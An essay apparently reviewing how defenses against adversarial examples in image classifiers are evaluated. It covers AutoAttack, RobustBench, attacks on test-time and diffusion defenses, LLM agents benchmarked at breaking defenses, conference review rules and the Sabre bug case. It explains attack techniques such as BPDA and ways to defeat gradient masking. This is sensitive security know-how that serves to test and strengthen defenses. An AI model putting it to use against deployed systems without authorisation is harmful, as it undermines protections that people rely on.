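One objection to a separate track is that good critiques already get published. The ICML award and the NeurIPS paper support this, as does an award-winning 2021 reassessment of reinforcement-learning results. But these were large studies. Schaeffer and colleagues say that reviewers are often indifferent to a critique because they never cared about the paper it criticizes, and sometimes hostile because they have ties to that paper's authors. Schaeffer and colleagues admit relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience, since hardly anyone has studied the question.

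Reviewers have a reason to be unimpressed by attacks that break a defense. Carlini called his own attack on the IEEE S&P defense "entirely uninteresting" because it took a change to one line of code, and Zhang and colleagues remark that breaking a defense no longer requires new ideas. Reviewers who look for novelty should therefore reject most such breaks, however useful they are to a reader who was about to build on the defense. In the proposed track, reviewers would instead consider how influential the criticized paper is and how much the critique changes what people believe. This would help with prominent defenses, but the break of an obscure one would still appear only as a note on a personal website.

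Very few people do this work, too. By May 2024 Carlini had broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones, and estimated he had spent nearly a quarter of his life on it. He thought hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could do the same. His slides for a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, said the field kept publishing defenses that are "broken by undergrads", which suggests the skill isn't very rare. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke a defense from one of the four top security conferences before he had posted his own attack. He excluded machine-learning conferences because they accept too many defenses.

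A shortage of rewards seems the more likely explanation, and criticizing colleagues' work can also damage professional relationships. Carlini expected his post to make him no friends, and several people he respected had tried to talk him out of it. He is established enough to take that risk, but a doctoral student who may need a job from the people being criticized is in a weaker position.

Critics can be wrong, and a mistaken refutation can damage the reputations of a defense's designers. For almost three weeks, anyone who looked up "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" could read a claim by some of the best-known people in the field that its robustness was close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues use this case as an example of how a refutations track could go wrong. They recommend strict reviewing, possibly over several rounds, with the original authors taking part.

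That would probably have caught the bug, since Fort found it soon after he started checking. But it also lets designers stall, and Carlini had already waited six weeks for an answer in the IEEE S&P case. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that reviewers check whether the designers had a proper chance to respond. A rule like this with a deadline would protect designers who respond, and those who don't couldn't block publication.

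## Can a leaderboard or an automatic attack replace a tailored one?

Few people know how to break defenses, and they can't test every new one. AutoAttack, a program released in 2020, lets anyone run a strong attack on an image classifier without tuning it. Its robustness scores seem accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but they can be far too high for defenses that randomize their answers or alter each image before classifying it. Those defenses still need a tailored attack.

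### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could evaluate a defense badly. They thought the cause was the need to fine-tune every available attack for each new defense. They blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and usual loss, and noted that most papers ran only PGD or a weaker version of it.

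AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool.

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size, aiming for any wrong class | 100 steps |
| APGD with the DLR loss | The same search with a different loss, aiming for one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
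| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Square Attack | Random search guided by the model's scores, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

The nine classes are the incorrect classes that the model scores highest on the original image. AutoAttack adjusts its step size as it runs, but it is still static because testers run the same program on every defense.

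### Setting the step size

PGD overshoots good points when its steps are large and may never reach them when its steps are small. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. Its first step size is twice the perturbation budget, enough to cross the whole allowed range.

Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels and the attack has 100 steps. The step size starts at 16 levels, and the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. For example, if only 15 of the first 22 steps raised the loss, the step size drops to 8 levels. The attack also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged. After each halving, it restarts from the best image so far, so the shorter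 steps search near that image.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on models that masked their gradients, where PGD did best with an extreme step size.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the outputs

A classifier picks the class with the largest logit, so multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change its answers. But it can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero, as happened with defensive distillation. If the logits are 10 for the correct class and 8 and 5 for two others, the correct class has a probability of about 88% and the gradient is useful. Multiplied by 100, the logits become 1000, 800 and 500, and the gradient rounds to zero.

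Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - c}{a_1 - a_3}$$

Here c is the logit of the correct class, r is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $a_1$ and $a_3$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. In the example, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4 before the multiplication and (800 − 1000)/(1000 − 500) = −0.4 after it. The loss is positive only when the model gives a wrong answer. The C&W attack's loss also avoids the softmax, but the multiplication would change it from −2 to −200, so a designer could in principle still mask its gradient with an extreme scale.

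An attack's result can depend heavily on its loss function. One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was still 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy loss, so it looked almost immune, but fell to 44.50% under APGD with the DLR loss.

### What re-testing found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, most of them published at leading conferences. For all but one model, it gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero, and a CIFAR-10 model fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues proposed it lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result its designers had obtained with 180 restarts of PGD.

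The variety of attacks mattered as much as the new loss. APGD with cross-entropy left one model with 89.48% accuracy, while two of the other attacks reduced it to zero. At worst, FAB was 59 percentage points behind the best attack on the same model, and Square Attack was 70 points behind. APGD with the DLR loss was never more than 12 points behind.

Croce and Hein also tested nine randomized models, after changing the program to average each gradient over 20 random draws and to leave out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can make them fail. Accuracy was lower than reported for all nine models, and by more than 10 points for seven. The accuracy of ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 52.8% to 26.3%, below the 32% that Tramèr and colleagues reached with a tailored attack. The two groups may not have tested identical versions, but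 tailoring an attack to a defense clearly does not guarantee a stronger attack.

Croce and Hein did not claim to have built the ultimate attack. They wanted AutoAttack to be the minimum test for any new defense.

### How RobustBench scores an entry

An earlier website, RobustML, collected robustness claims and relied on outsiders to send in attacks, but they seldom did. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard whose maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model and publish its clean and robust accuracy, so the basic results don't depend on volunteers.

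The budget is 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 under the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. The maintainers use a fixed sample of 5,000 ImageNet images to save time. Separate rankings cover natural corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker. Designers must have a public paper and share the trained model with the maintainers. They can temporarily post a score they measured themselves, which the maintainers mark as unverified.

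The process is slow but repeatable. Evaluating one CIFAR-10 network took 11.8 hours on a single GPU, and its score barely changed across four runs with different random seeds.

### The defenses it excludes

RobustBench accepts only models that generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimization while classifying. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues had seen many defenses break these rules and stop standard attacks without becoming much more robust.

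Against a model that rounds its inputs, a tester needs either gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or BPDA, which is difficult to standardize because someone has to choose a differentiable approximation for each defense. A randomized model makes gradient estimates noisy. It may also classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the definition of robust accuracy has to change. If a model optimizes at test time, the attacker must differentiate through the whole optimization, which can take a great deal of computation or be impractical, and usually has to write a special loss for it.

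The maintainers admit that these rules could discourage research on the excluded defenses. They preferred a short list of reliable scores to an open list with inflated ones, and said they would relax the rules once someone found a dependable standard test. This is sensible, but RobustBench gets reliable scores from a fixed attack partly by excluding the defenses that most need a tailored attack.

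### How an outside attack corrects a score

If another attack reduces a defense's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard's maintainers publish the lower figure as the best known robust accuracy. They invite outsiders to submit such attacks.

AutoAttack also checks automatically for a known sign of gradient masking. It prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The leaderboard's maintainers then flag the entry as possibly unreliable.

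k-Winners-Take-All is a defense with a jagged loss surface, and its designers claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, with its Square Attack component responsible for more than 10 points of the drop. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16%. AutoAttack was therefore enough to refute the original claim, but its 18.50% figure still overstated the robustness of an almost worthless defense.

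### The leaders and the trend since 2020

The *robustbench* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, has a copy of the project's documentation that includes the CIFAR-10 ranking. The copy dates from the last change to the code, in March 2025. A large network from the ICML 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* ranked first, with 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a method from June 2024 that modifies a network after training, ranked second with 73.10%.

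The table shows the best models in that ranking by date of publication, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Published | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 8 points between October 2020 and 2024. That is slow progress for a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, and the best model still failed on more than a quarter of the images. In 2021, the top models were all variants of PGD adversarial training with additions such as extra training data.

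RobustBench's code last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Five months later, the maintainers had neither changed it again nor archived the project. Researchers still rely on RobustBench, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. That paper also notes that RobustBench lists only robust models, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy each one gives up compared with an ordinary network. The gap in clean accuracy has narrowed over the years but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

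### Defenses that optimize at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defenses that adjust the image or the network during classification. All nine defenses were less robust than their papers had reported. The table gives six of the results, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. "Model alone" is the robust accuracy of the same network without the test-time step.

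| Defense | Reported | After re-evaluation | Model alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

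The first three defenses and one other in the study made a robust network slightly worse. Score-based purification did make an undefended network more robust, but it also made the network 176 times slower. Ordinary adversarial training adds more robustness without that slowdown.

Some designers of defenses got misleading results from AutoAttack because they used it to transfer images between models, which it was not built to do. The designers of the neural ODE defense ran it on the underlying network and then tested the full defense on the resulting images. By design, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an attack. The underlying network was already robust, so most of the images they transferred were clean. Croce, Gowal and colleagues repeated this test and measured an accuracy of 60.9%. When they instead transferred APGD's images, including those where the attack had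 failed on the underlying network, accuracy fell to 52.2%. The same mistake explains why AutoAttack seemed weaker than the older C&W attack in the evaluation of the reversal defense.

The anti-adversary defense shows how a fixed set of attacks can fail against the same defense. Before classifying an image, it changes the image to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts. This almost never changes the answer, so it can't make the network more robust. But it flattens the loss and hides small changes in the scores, which hinders both PGD and Square Attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues used RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted label, and got 66.6% both with and without the defense.

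For another of the nine defenses, the designers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible. Croce, Gowal and colleagues approximated the defense's gradient with BPDA and reduced its accuracy from 34.5% to 5.6%, at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

The most effective attack differed from one defense to the next, so a standard test for this group is hard to write. But every attack combined techniques that other researchers had already published, and the difficult part was choosing which ones to combine.

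RobustBench's rules don't separate these defenses perfectly. Croce, Gowal and colleagues classed the neural ODE layer as a test-time defense, but RobustBench's ranking includes a larger network with the same layer, in 17th place with 64.20%.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure (2022) adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a clean picture over many small steps. Its designers hoped this would also remove the attacker's changes. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), they tested it with AutoAttack, using an estimate of the gradient, and reported 70.64% on CIFAR-10. That is higher than any entry from 2022 or earlier in RobustBench's ranking.

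*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned such results because the usual white-box attacks were designed mostly for adversarially trained networks and might not be the best choice against purification.

Computing the full gradient through dozens of cleaning steps also takes more memory than most graphics processors have. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purification method, describes an attack that avoids this problem with gradient checkpointing. The attacker stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which takes longer. The attack uses this exact gradient in PGD, with many steps and many random draws. DiffPure's accuracy under the attack was between 41% and 46%, depending on the purification settings.

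The gap of about 25 points is only a rough measure of AutoAttack's error, because the two evaluations may differ in more than the attack and the second comes from competitors. But later studies also found that the first figure was too high.

### Overfitting to a known attack

Designers can download AutoAttack and run it repeatedly while developing a defense. A designer who trains fifty variants and publishes the one that scores best against AutoAttack has partly selected for whatever happens to stop AutoAttack, even without meaning to cheat. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues invited outside attacks partly because they worried about this.

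An additional attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points for the three leading CIFAR-10 models in 2021. This is only mildly reassuring, because the additional attack uses gradient steps to target one wrong class after another, much as AutoAttack does. A very different attack would be a better check.

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" did well under AutoAttack but much worse under a tailored attack. This can happen even if the designers didn't tune the defense to AutoAttack, because a new kind of defense can stop a known attack by accident. A reader who sees only the AutoAttack score can't distinguish tuning or accident from real robustness.

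Attacks can also overfit to the models they are tested on. Researchers used to test new attacks mostly on two well-known adversarially trained models. On one of them, the best and second-best attacks in the RobustBench records differed by only 0.03 points, so a new attack could look like progress just by exploiting that model's peculiarities. Researchers can test attacks more broadly by downloading RobustBench's collection of more than 80 models.

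A low AutoAttack score shows that a defense is not robust, provided the code is correct. A high score is good evidence of robustness for the kinds of networks that people have attacked many times before, but weak evidence for anything new.

### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They were thinking of fixed programs, which can't read a paper, find the important part of a defense, or write a new loss function. Language models can try to do these things, and two of the 2020 researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped measure how well the models do them.

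To build the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 possible defenses. The researchers then manually selected 211 clearly distinct defenses with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they got the code of only 46 papers to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Some of the 46 papers had several implementations, so the benchmark contains 51. The researchers also added 24 tidy versions of published defenses from a self-study course, to compare exercises with real research code.

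The language model works as an agent that can write files, run code and use the results to decide what to do next. It gets the defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must return altered images within that budget. An attack counts as a success if it pushes accuracy below half the clean accuracy.

Under this rule, no agent should reach 100%, because some defenses work. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy, so an attacker would have to reduce its accuracy to below half of that, 43.57%. AutoAttack reduces it to 44.04% and would narrowly fail. The benchmark includes a few defenses of this type, though the researchers avoided near-duplicates.

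### What the agents could do in 2025

Agents built for other programming tasks broke none of the defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues therefore split the work into four steps. The agent first gets the defense to run on an image, then makes it differentiable, then tries a single-step gradient attack, and finally extends that attack to PGD.

Using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many failures had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Excluding those 16 would raise the agent's success rate from 21% to 31%.

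Agents also struggled with gradient masking. When the gradient existed but gave no useful direction for an attack, they never found the right fix. In one case, the agent wrote its own gradient function, which returned the sum of the pixels. Giving an agent the paper describing a successful attack on a defense hardly helped.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented newer results at ICML in July 2025. The table combines them with those from the March preprint.

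| Attacker | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The preprint reports 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the text but 17% in a figure caption. The rise from 13% to 37% also exaggerates the improvement, because the higher figure combines several agents. Single models rose from 13% to 30%. Scores on the exercises did not reliably predict scores on real code, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises but broke less than half as many real defenses.

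These results weaken the 2020 claim but don't refute it. An agent that reads a defense's code and writes an attack for it has automated an adaptive attack in the ordinary sense. But the researchers acknowledge that gradient-free search alone can break many defenses, so some of these successes may not have required any insight into the defense. The four steps also lead to PGD, while human experts broke several of the hardest defenses by inventing a new objective.

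The public viewer for the agents' logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published scores therefore describe models from 2025 or earlier and probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. Old libraries and messy code caused many of the failures, and better programming agents should handle both more easily. These scores don't show whether agents have also become better at finding the weak point of an unfamiliar defense.

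### Running an agent on a submission

In the preprint, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. A conference could afford that for every submitted defense. Reviewers could check a successful attack without trusting the agent, by confirming that each image stays within the perturbation budget and that the defense misclassifies it.

Reviewers would learn much less from a failed attack, and they should not treat it as a pass for the defense. The agent might have spent its time dealing with a missing library, so reviewers would need the log to see how far it got, and perhaps its score on the binarization test.

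The bigger obstacle is code that doesn't run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues had to discard more than three quarters of the defenses they had selected, even though all had public code. A conference that wanted to use agents would first have to require a working copy of each defense, with its software environment and trained model. Designers could then run the same agent before submitting and fix whatever it found. Some would overfit to the agent, but that is harder than overfitting to AutoAttack because the agent can write a different attack each time.

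## Do conferences and reviewers enforce the norm?

The four leading security conferences don't require an adaptive attack in their current calls for papers. Two of them require papers on the security of machine learning to state a threat model, and also ask to see the code during review. Enforcing the norm is therefore up to individual reviewers, who have accepted some defense papers that included no adaptive attack and at least two whose published results were mathematically impossible.

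### Rules on threat models

The four conferences are USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

Under USENIX's guidance page for machine-learning papers submitted to its 2027 symposium, every paper should have a threat model that covers the attackers, the parts of the system they can target, and how general and practical the attack is. Papers on robustness must involve an adversary who deliberately interferes with the system, so a study of random noise would be out of scope. The page lists adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection as suitable topics, but it doesn't mention adaptive attacks.

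ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 requires the same four parts, and authors who think their paper needs no threat model must justify omitting it. CCS also requires authors to link their evaluation to the threat model, which is the closest any of the four conferences comes to the norm. If designers claim that their defense withstands an attacker who knows how it works, an evaluation linked to that claim should include such an attacker. A reviewer could cite this rule when requesting an adaptive attack.

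Other parts of the CCS call could work against such a request. CCS prefers attacks that generalize across models and excludes collections of "trial-and-error probes", whereas an adaptive attack targets one defense. This rule is probably meant for papers whose main contribution is an attack, but it could also exclude a critic who breaks a single defense. CCS also wants threat models that could occur in practice, which designers might cite to object to an attacker with full knowledge, even though adaptive evaluations assume such an attacker on principle.

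Specifying a threat model doesn't make a test adaptive. Researchers could specify a white-box attacker with a budget of 8/255, then run ten steps of PGD through a layer that blocks the gradient. This would meet the USENIX requirement, but the resulting robust accuracy would be meaningless.

IEEE S&P and NDSS have no special threat-model rule for machine-learning papers in 2027. NDSS warns that it may reject papers without review if their main contribution is to AI or machine learning. S&P has no written rule on how to evaluate defenses, although Nicolas Papernot, an expert on the subject, is one of the two program chairs in charge of its 2027 reviewing. He co-wrote both the defensive distillation paper and the 2019 checklist.

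### Access to the code

| Conference | Threat model for papers on ML security | Code during review | New experiments before acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Required | Required, or an explanation | Small changes only |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required, or a justification | Required, or an explanation | Minor experiments |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | No special rule | Strongly encouraged | Only material that reviewers request during the rebuttal |
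| NDSS 2027 | No special rule | Not required | Major revision possible |

In 2026, USENIX began requiring authors to share their code and data at submission, and announced that reviewers would use them in their evaluation. The conference keeps most of this policy in USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which covers the 2027 symposium. Authors now get three extra days to upload the material, after which they may not change it. (USENIX has also stopped accepting the replication papers that it invited in 2026.)

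CCS gives authors the same three days and rejects any paper whose code changes afterwards. Its reviewers may also reject a paper if they need missing code to judge a central claim and the authors have no convincing reason for withholding it. These deadlines help anyone who wants to test a defense adaptively, because the tester has to design the attack for one fixed version.

IEEE S&P and NDSS evaluate code mainly after they have accepted a paper. For 2027, S&P will check whether the material is available, works and reproduces the results. These checks can reveal missing files and invented numbers, but not necessarily a faulty attack. If a bug stops an attack from finding adversarial examples, rerunning the code will reproduce the defense's high accuracy.

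### Requesting another attack

A reviewer who notices that a paper lacks an adaptive attack needs a way to request one before the final decision. NDSS makes this easiest because its reviewers can ask for a major revision with new experiments. In the summer 2026 cycle, authors had three weeks between the tentative notification date and the resubmission deadline. That is probably enough time for an expert to attack one defense, since Carlini and three colleagues broke thirteen in about two months, but it may be too short for designers who have never broken one.

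USENIX abolished major revisions in 2026. For 2027, its reviewers can require changes as a condition of acceptance, but only changes that are very unlikely to reduce their enthusiasm for the paper. A serious adaptive attack could reduce their enthusiasm a great deal, so reviewers who want one would have to raise it during the rebuttal period or reject the paper. CCS allows minor additional experiments, while S&P has no conditional acceptance but lets reviewers request new material in some rebuttals.

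USENIX, CCS and S&P also tell reviewers that they don't have to read optional appendices. If designers put their adaptive evaluation in an appendix to save space, reviewers might not check it.

### General criteria at machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS asks reviewers whether a paper's claims are well supported and whether its authors are honest about its weaknesses. A reviewer who knows how defenses fail can use these criteria to reject a robustness claim based on a weak attack, but one from another field may see a table full of attacks and conclude that the claim is well supported.

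NeurIPS authors also complete a checklist on matters such as limitations and reproducibility. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on it is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations. This encourages honest answers, but it also makes the checklist an aid to reviewers rather than a set of conditions for acceptance.

IEEE SaTML, a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, invited novel attacks and defenses in its 2026 announcement. The announcement doesn't specify how to test either, but it is short, so the omission is weak evidence that the conference has no rule.

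### What reviewers accept in practice

The reviews themselves would be the best evidence of reviewers' habits. ICLR publishes its reviews on OpenReview, so a researcher could count how often reviewers requested an adaptive attack, and check whether the defense's designers ran it and whether it affected the decision. The available figures, from Carlini and his colleagues, count adaptive attacks in papers that reviewers accepted, so they don't show how often reviewers requested one.

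Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, discusses thirteen defenses he had just helped to break. Reviewers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted all thirteen papers, including three with no adaptive attack, so they did not treat an adaptive attack as a strict condition of acceptance. The other ten papers included one, but that doesn't show that reviewers insisted on it, because the designers may have included it without being asked. The sample is also small and hand-picked.

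Carlini worried more about papers that did address gradient masking. The researchers argued at length that their results didn't come from breaking the attacker's optimizer, and he thought they were wrong in every case. Reviewers who knew about gradient masking could therefore find a section that seemed to rule it out. They would have had to examine the attack closely or run a better one to see that the argument was wrong.

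There is some evidence that reviewers filter out weak work. Carlini wrote that many defenses with obvious flaws appear as preprints and never get into a conference. However, he gave no figures, and reviewers could have rejected these papers for other reasons.

He also thought reviewers were rewarding the wrong claims. In his experience, they accepted a defense only if it claimed high accuracy under every threat model, and rejected good papers with more limited claims. If he is right, reviewers were encouraging designers to make the claims that are easiest to refute. This is one experienced researcher's impression from 2020.

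### The Sabre case

S&P accepted *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) for its May 2024 conference. The paper proposed removing adversarial noise from an image by filtering its frequencies and reconstructing it. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, published on 6 May, reported that Sabre's robustness came from a bug in the code used to test it.

Readers could see something was wrong without looking at the code. One figure showed over 60% accuracy on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker with this budget can turn every image into the same gray square, so accuracy should have been no higher than about 10%. The 2019 checklist paper had warned about this case.

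Another result showed 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the strongest attack can't raise accuracy above its level on clean images. According to Carlini, the designers replied that Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which improves accuracy. That might explain the increase, but the evaluation is still flawed because, as Carlini pointed out, leaving the images unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper.

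#### The first correction

Sabre's designers had tested it with BPDA, a technique invented to get around gradient masking. But they had applied BPDA to Sabre's image transformation, where it wasn't needed and caused gradient masking instead. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line, so that the attack used the transformation's own gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

#### The added rounding step

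Carlini told the designers about the bug. They replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and sent a new version with a component that the paper had not described. This component rounds pixel values to a number of decimal places that depends on the attacker's budget. The formula in the code gives zero decimal places at a budget of 0.3, so every pixel becomes black or white. At 8/255 it gives one decimal place, the same rounding that defeats PGD in the earlier example of gradient masking.

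This time the attack needed BPDA, because rounding destroys the gradient, but the designers had not used it for this step. Carlini changed one line to add it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that robust accuracy then fell below baseline.

Sabre's designers said they left such details out because conference papers have limited space and the details weren't fundamental to the method. Carlini answered that the paper should have described the component unless the defense was secure without it. His argument is convincing, since the defense had 0% robust accuracy without the component. A reader who built Sabre from the published description would have had no protection against this attack.

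#### The second revision

The designers then said this fix was also incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini published his account before he had the details. The new code reached him in late May, about a week after the conference began. It changed about 300 lines, and again the paper described none of the changes.

This time Carlini disabled one line of code, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again. He revised *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* to report this result.

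| Version | Correction to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Remove BPDA from the image transformation | 0% |
| With rounding added | Apply BPDA to the rounding | Below baseline levels |
| With about 300 lines changed | Disable one line | 0% |

Carlini accepted that it was reasonable for the designers to correct a bug in their released code, but he objected that they kept changing the defense itself. An adaptive attack is supposed to come after the defense is fully specified, but the designers changed the specification after each successful attack. By the end, critics were no longer testing the defense that the reviewers had accepted.

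### An earlier paper with impossible results

The year before, S&P had accepted another defense with impossible results. Carlini doesn't name the paper, but he describes two of its figures. One showed attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.5, though pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Changing each pixel by up to 1 is enough to turn any image into any other, so the attack should have succeeded every time.

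The other figure showed the defense resisting an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image. In most MNIST images the whole digit lies within that area, so the attacker could erase a 7 and draw a 1, and the classifier would have no way to recover the original digit.

With these two papers, reviewers at S&P, a leading conference, missed errors two years in a row that anyone could have found from the figures. But Carlini selected both papers because their results were impossible, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the defenses accepted at S&P are flawed.

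### Why reviewers miss such errors

#### Expertise and time

Carlini estimated in 2020 that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving between fifty and a hundred papers on defenses. With that many submissions, some will probably go to reviewers who don't know how to evaluate them. Suppose a conference receives 75 defenses and gives each one three reviewers chosen at random. If half of the available reviewers are qualified, about nine papers, or one in eight, get no qualified reviewer. If 80% are qualified, the expected number is still 0.6, so in many years at least one paper would have no qualified reviewer.

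Conferences could assign reviewers more carefully. ACM CCS has a separate committee for papers on the security of machine learning, but it still warns authors that any member of the program committee may have to review any paper.

Reviewers are also busy volunteers, and Carlini notes that they often receive a stack of papers just after finishing their own submissions. The four conferences now limit each author to six or seven submissions per cycle. IEEE S&P accepts so many papers that it plans to limit each talk to five to seven minutes. The conferences are under pressure, but these facts don't establish how long anyone spent reviewing Sabre.

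Carlini concluded that the S&P reviewers were either unable to do the work or too overworked to do it properly. He inferred this from the published papers, not from the reviews or interviews with reviewers. Lack of expertise seems the better explanation for these two papers. A reviewer who knew the gray-square argument could have rejected Sabre's figure in a minute, and more time might not have helped a reviewer who didn't know it.

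Carlini also suggested that people underestimate how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples. He compared a new defense to a claimed proof that P = NP, a famous open problem in computer science. A reviewer from another field would be suspicious of such a proof and ask for an expert, but reviewers don't seem to react the same way to a claim of high robust accuracy.

#### Designers testing their own work

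Designers have little reason to attack their own defense as hard as they can. Carlini describes how someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it would have a negative result that conferences are unlikely to publish. He thinks designers do bad evaluations because they have limited time and nobody makes them spend it on strong attacks, not because they intend to.

The thirteen defenses are consistent with this explanation, because most of the designers had tried an adaptive attack and none had found one strong enough. They are equally consistent with Carlini's other explanation, that designing a good attack is difficult. We can't tell from this sample how much each contributed.

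Incentives could also explain why the errors in Sabre's evaluation kept favoring the defense, even if the designers were honest. Designers have a strong reason to look for a bug when an attack unexpectedly reduces accuracy to zero, but they may stop looking when accuracy stays high, because that is the result they hoped for. The bugs that remain are then mostly ones that make the defense look better.

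#### Missing code

Reviewers with the code could have found the misplaced use of BPDA and fixed it as easily as Carlini did, so the Sabre case gives some support to the artifact rules at USENIX and CCS. Few reviewers are likely to read a repository line by line, though. Missing code also can't be the main reason S&P accepted the paper, because reviewers could see from the published figures alone that the evaluation was wrong.

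Earlier access to the code would have been more useful after the first break. If S&P had kept a copy from the time of submission, the designers and their critic could have agreed on which version the paper described, and any component added later would clearly have been a new defense.

#### Correcting the record

Carlini's appeal to the S&P program chairs did not get him the missing details. This helps explain why a paper can keep its standing after someone has broken its defense. It doesn't explain why reviewers accept flawed papers, and one case is not enough to show how conferences usually handle such requests.

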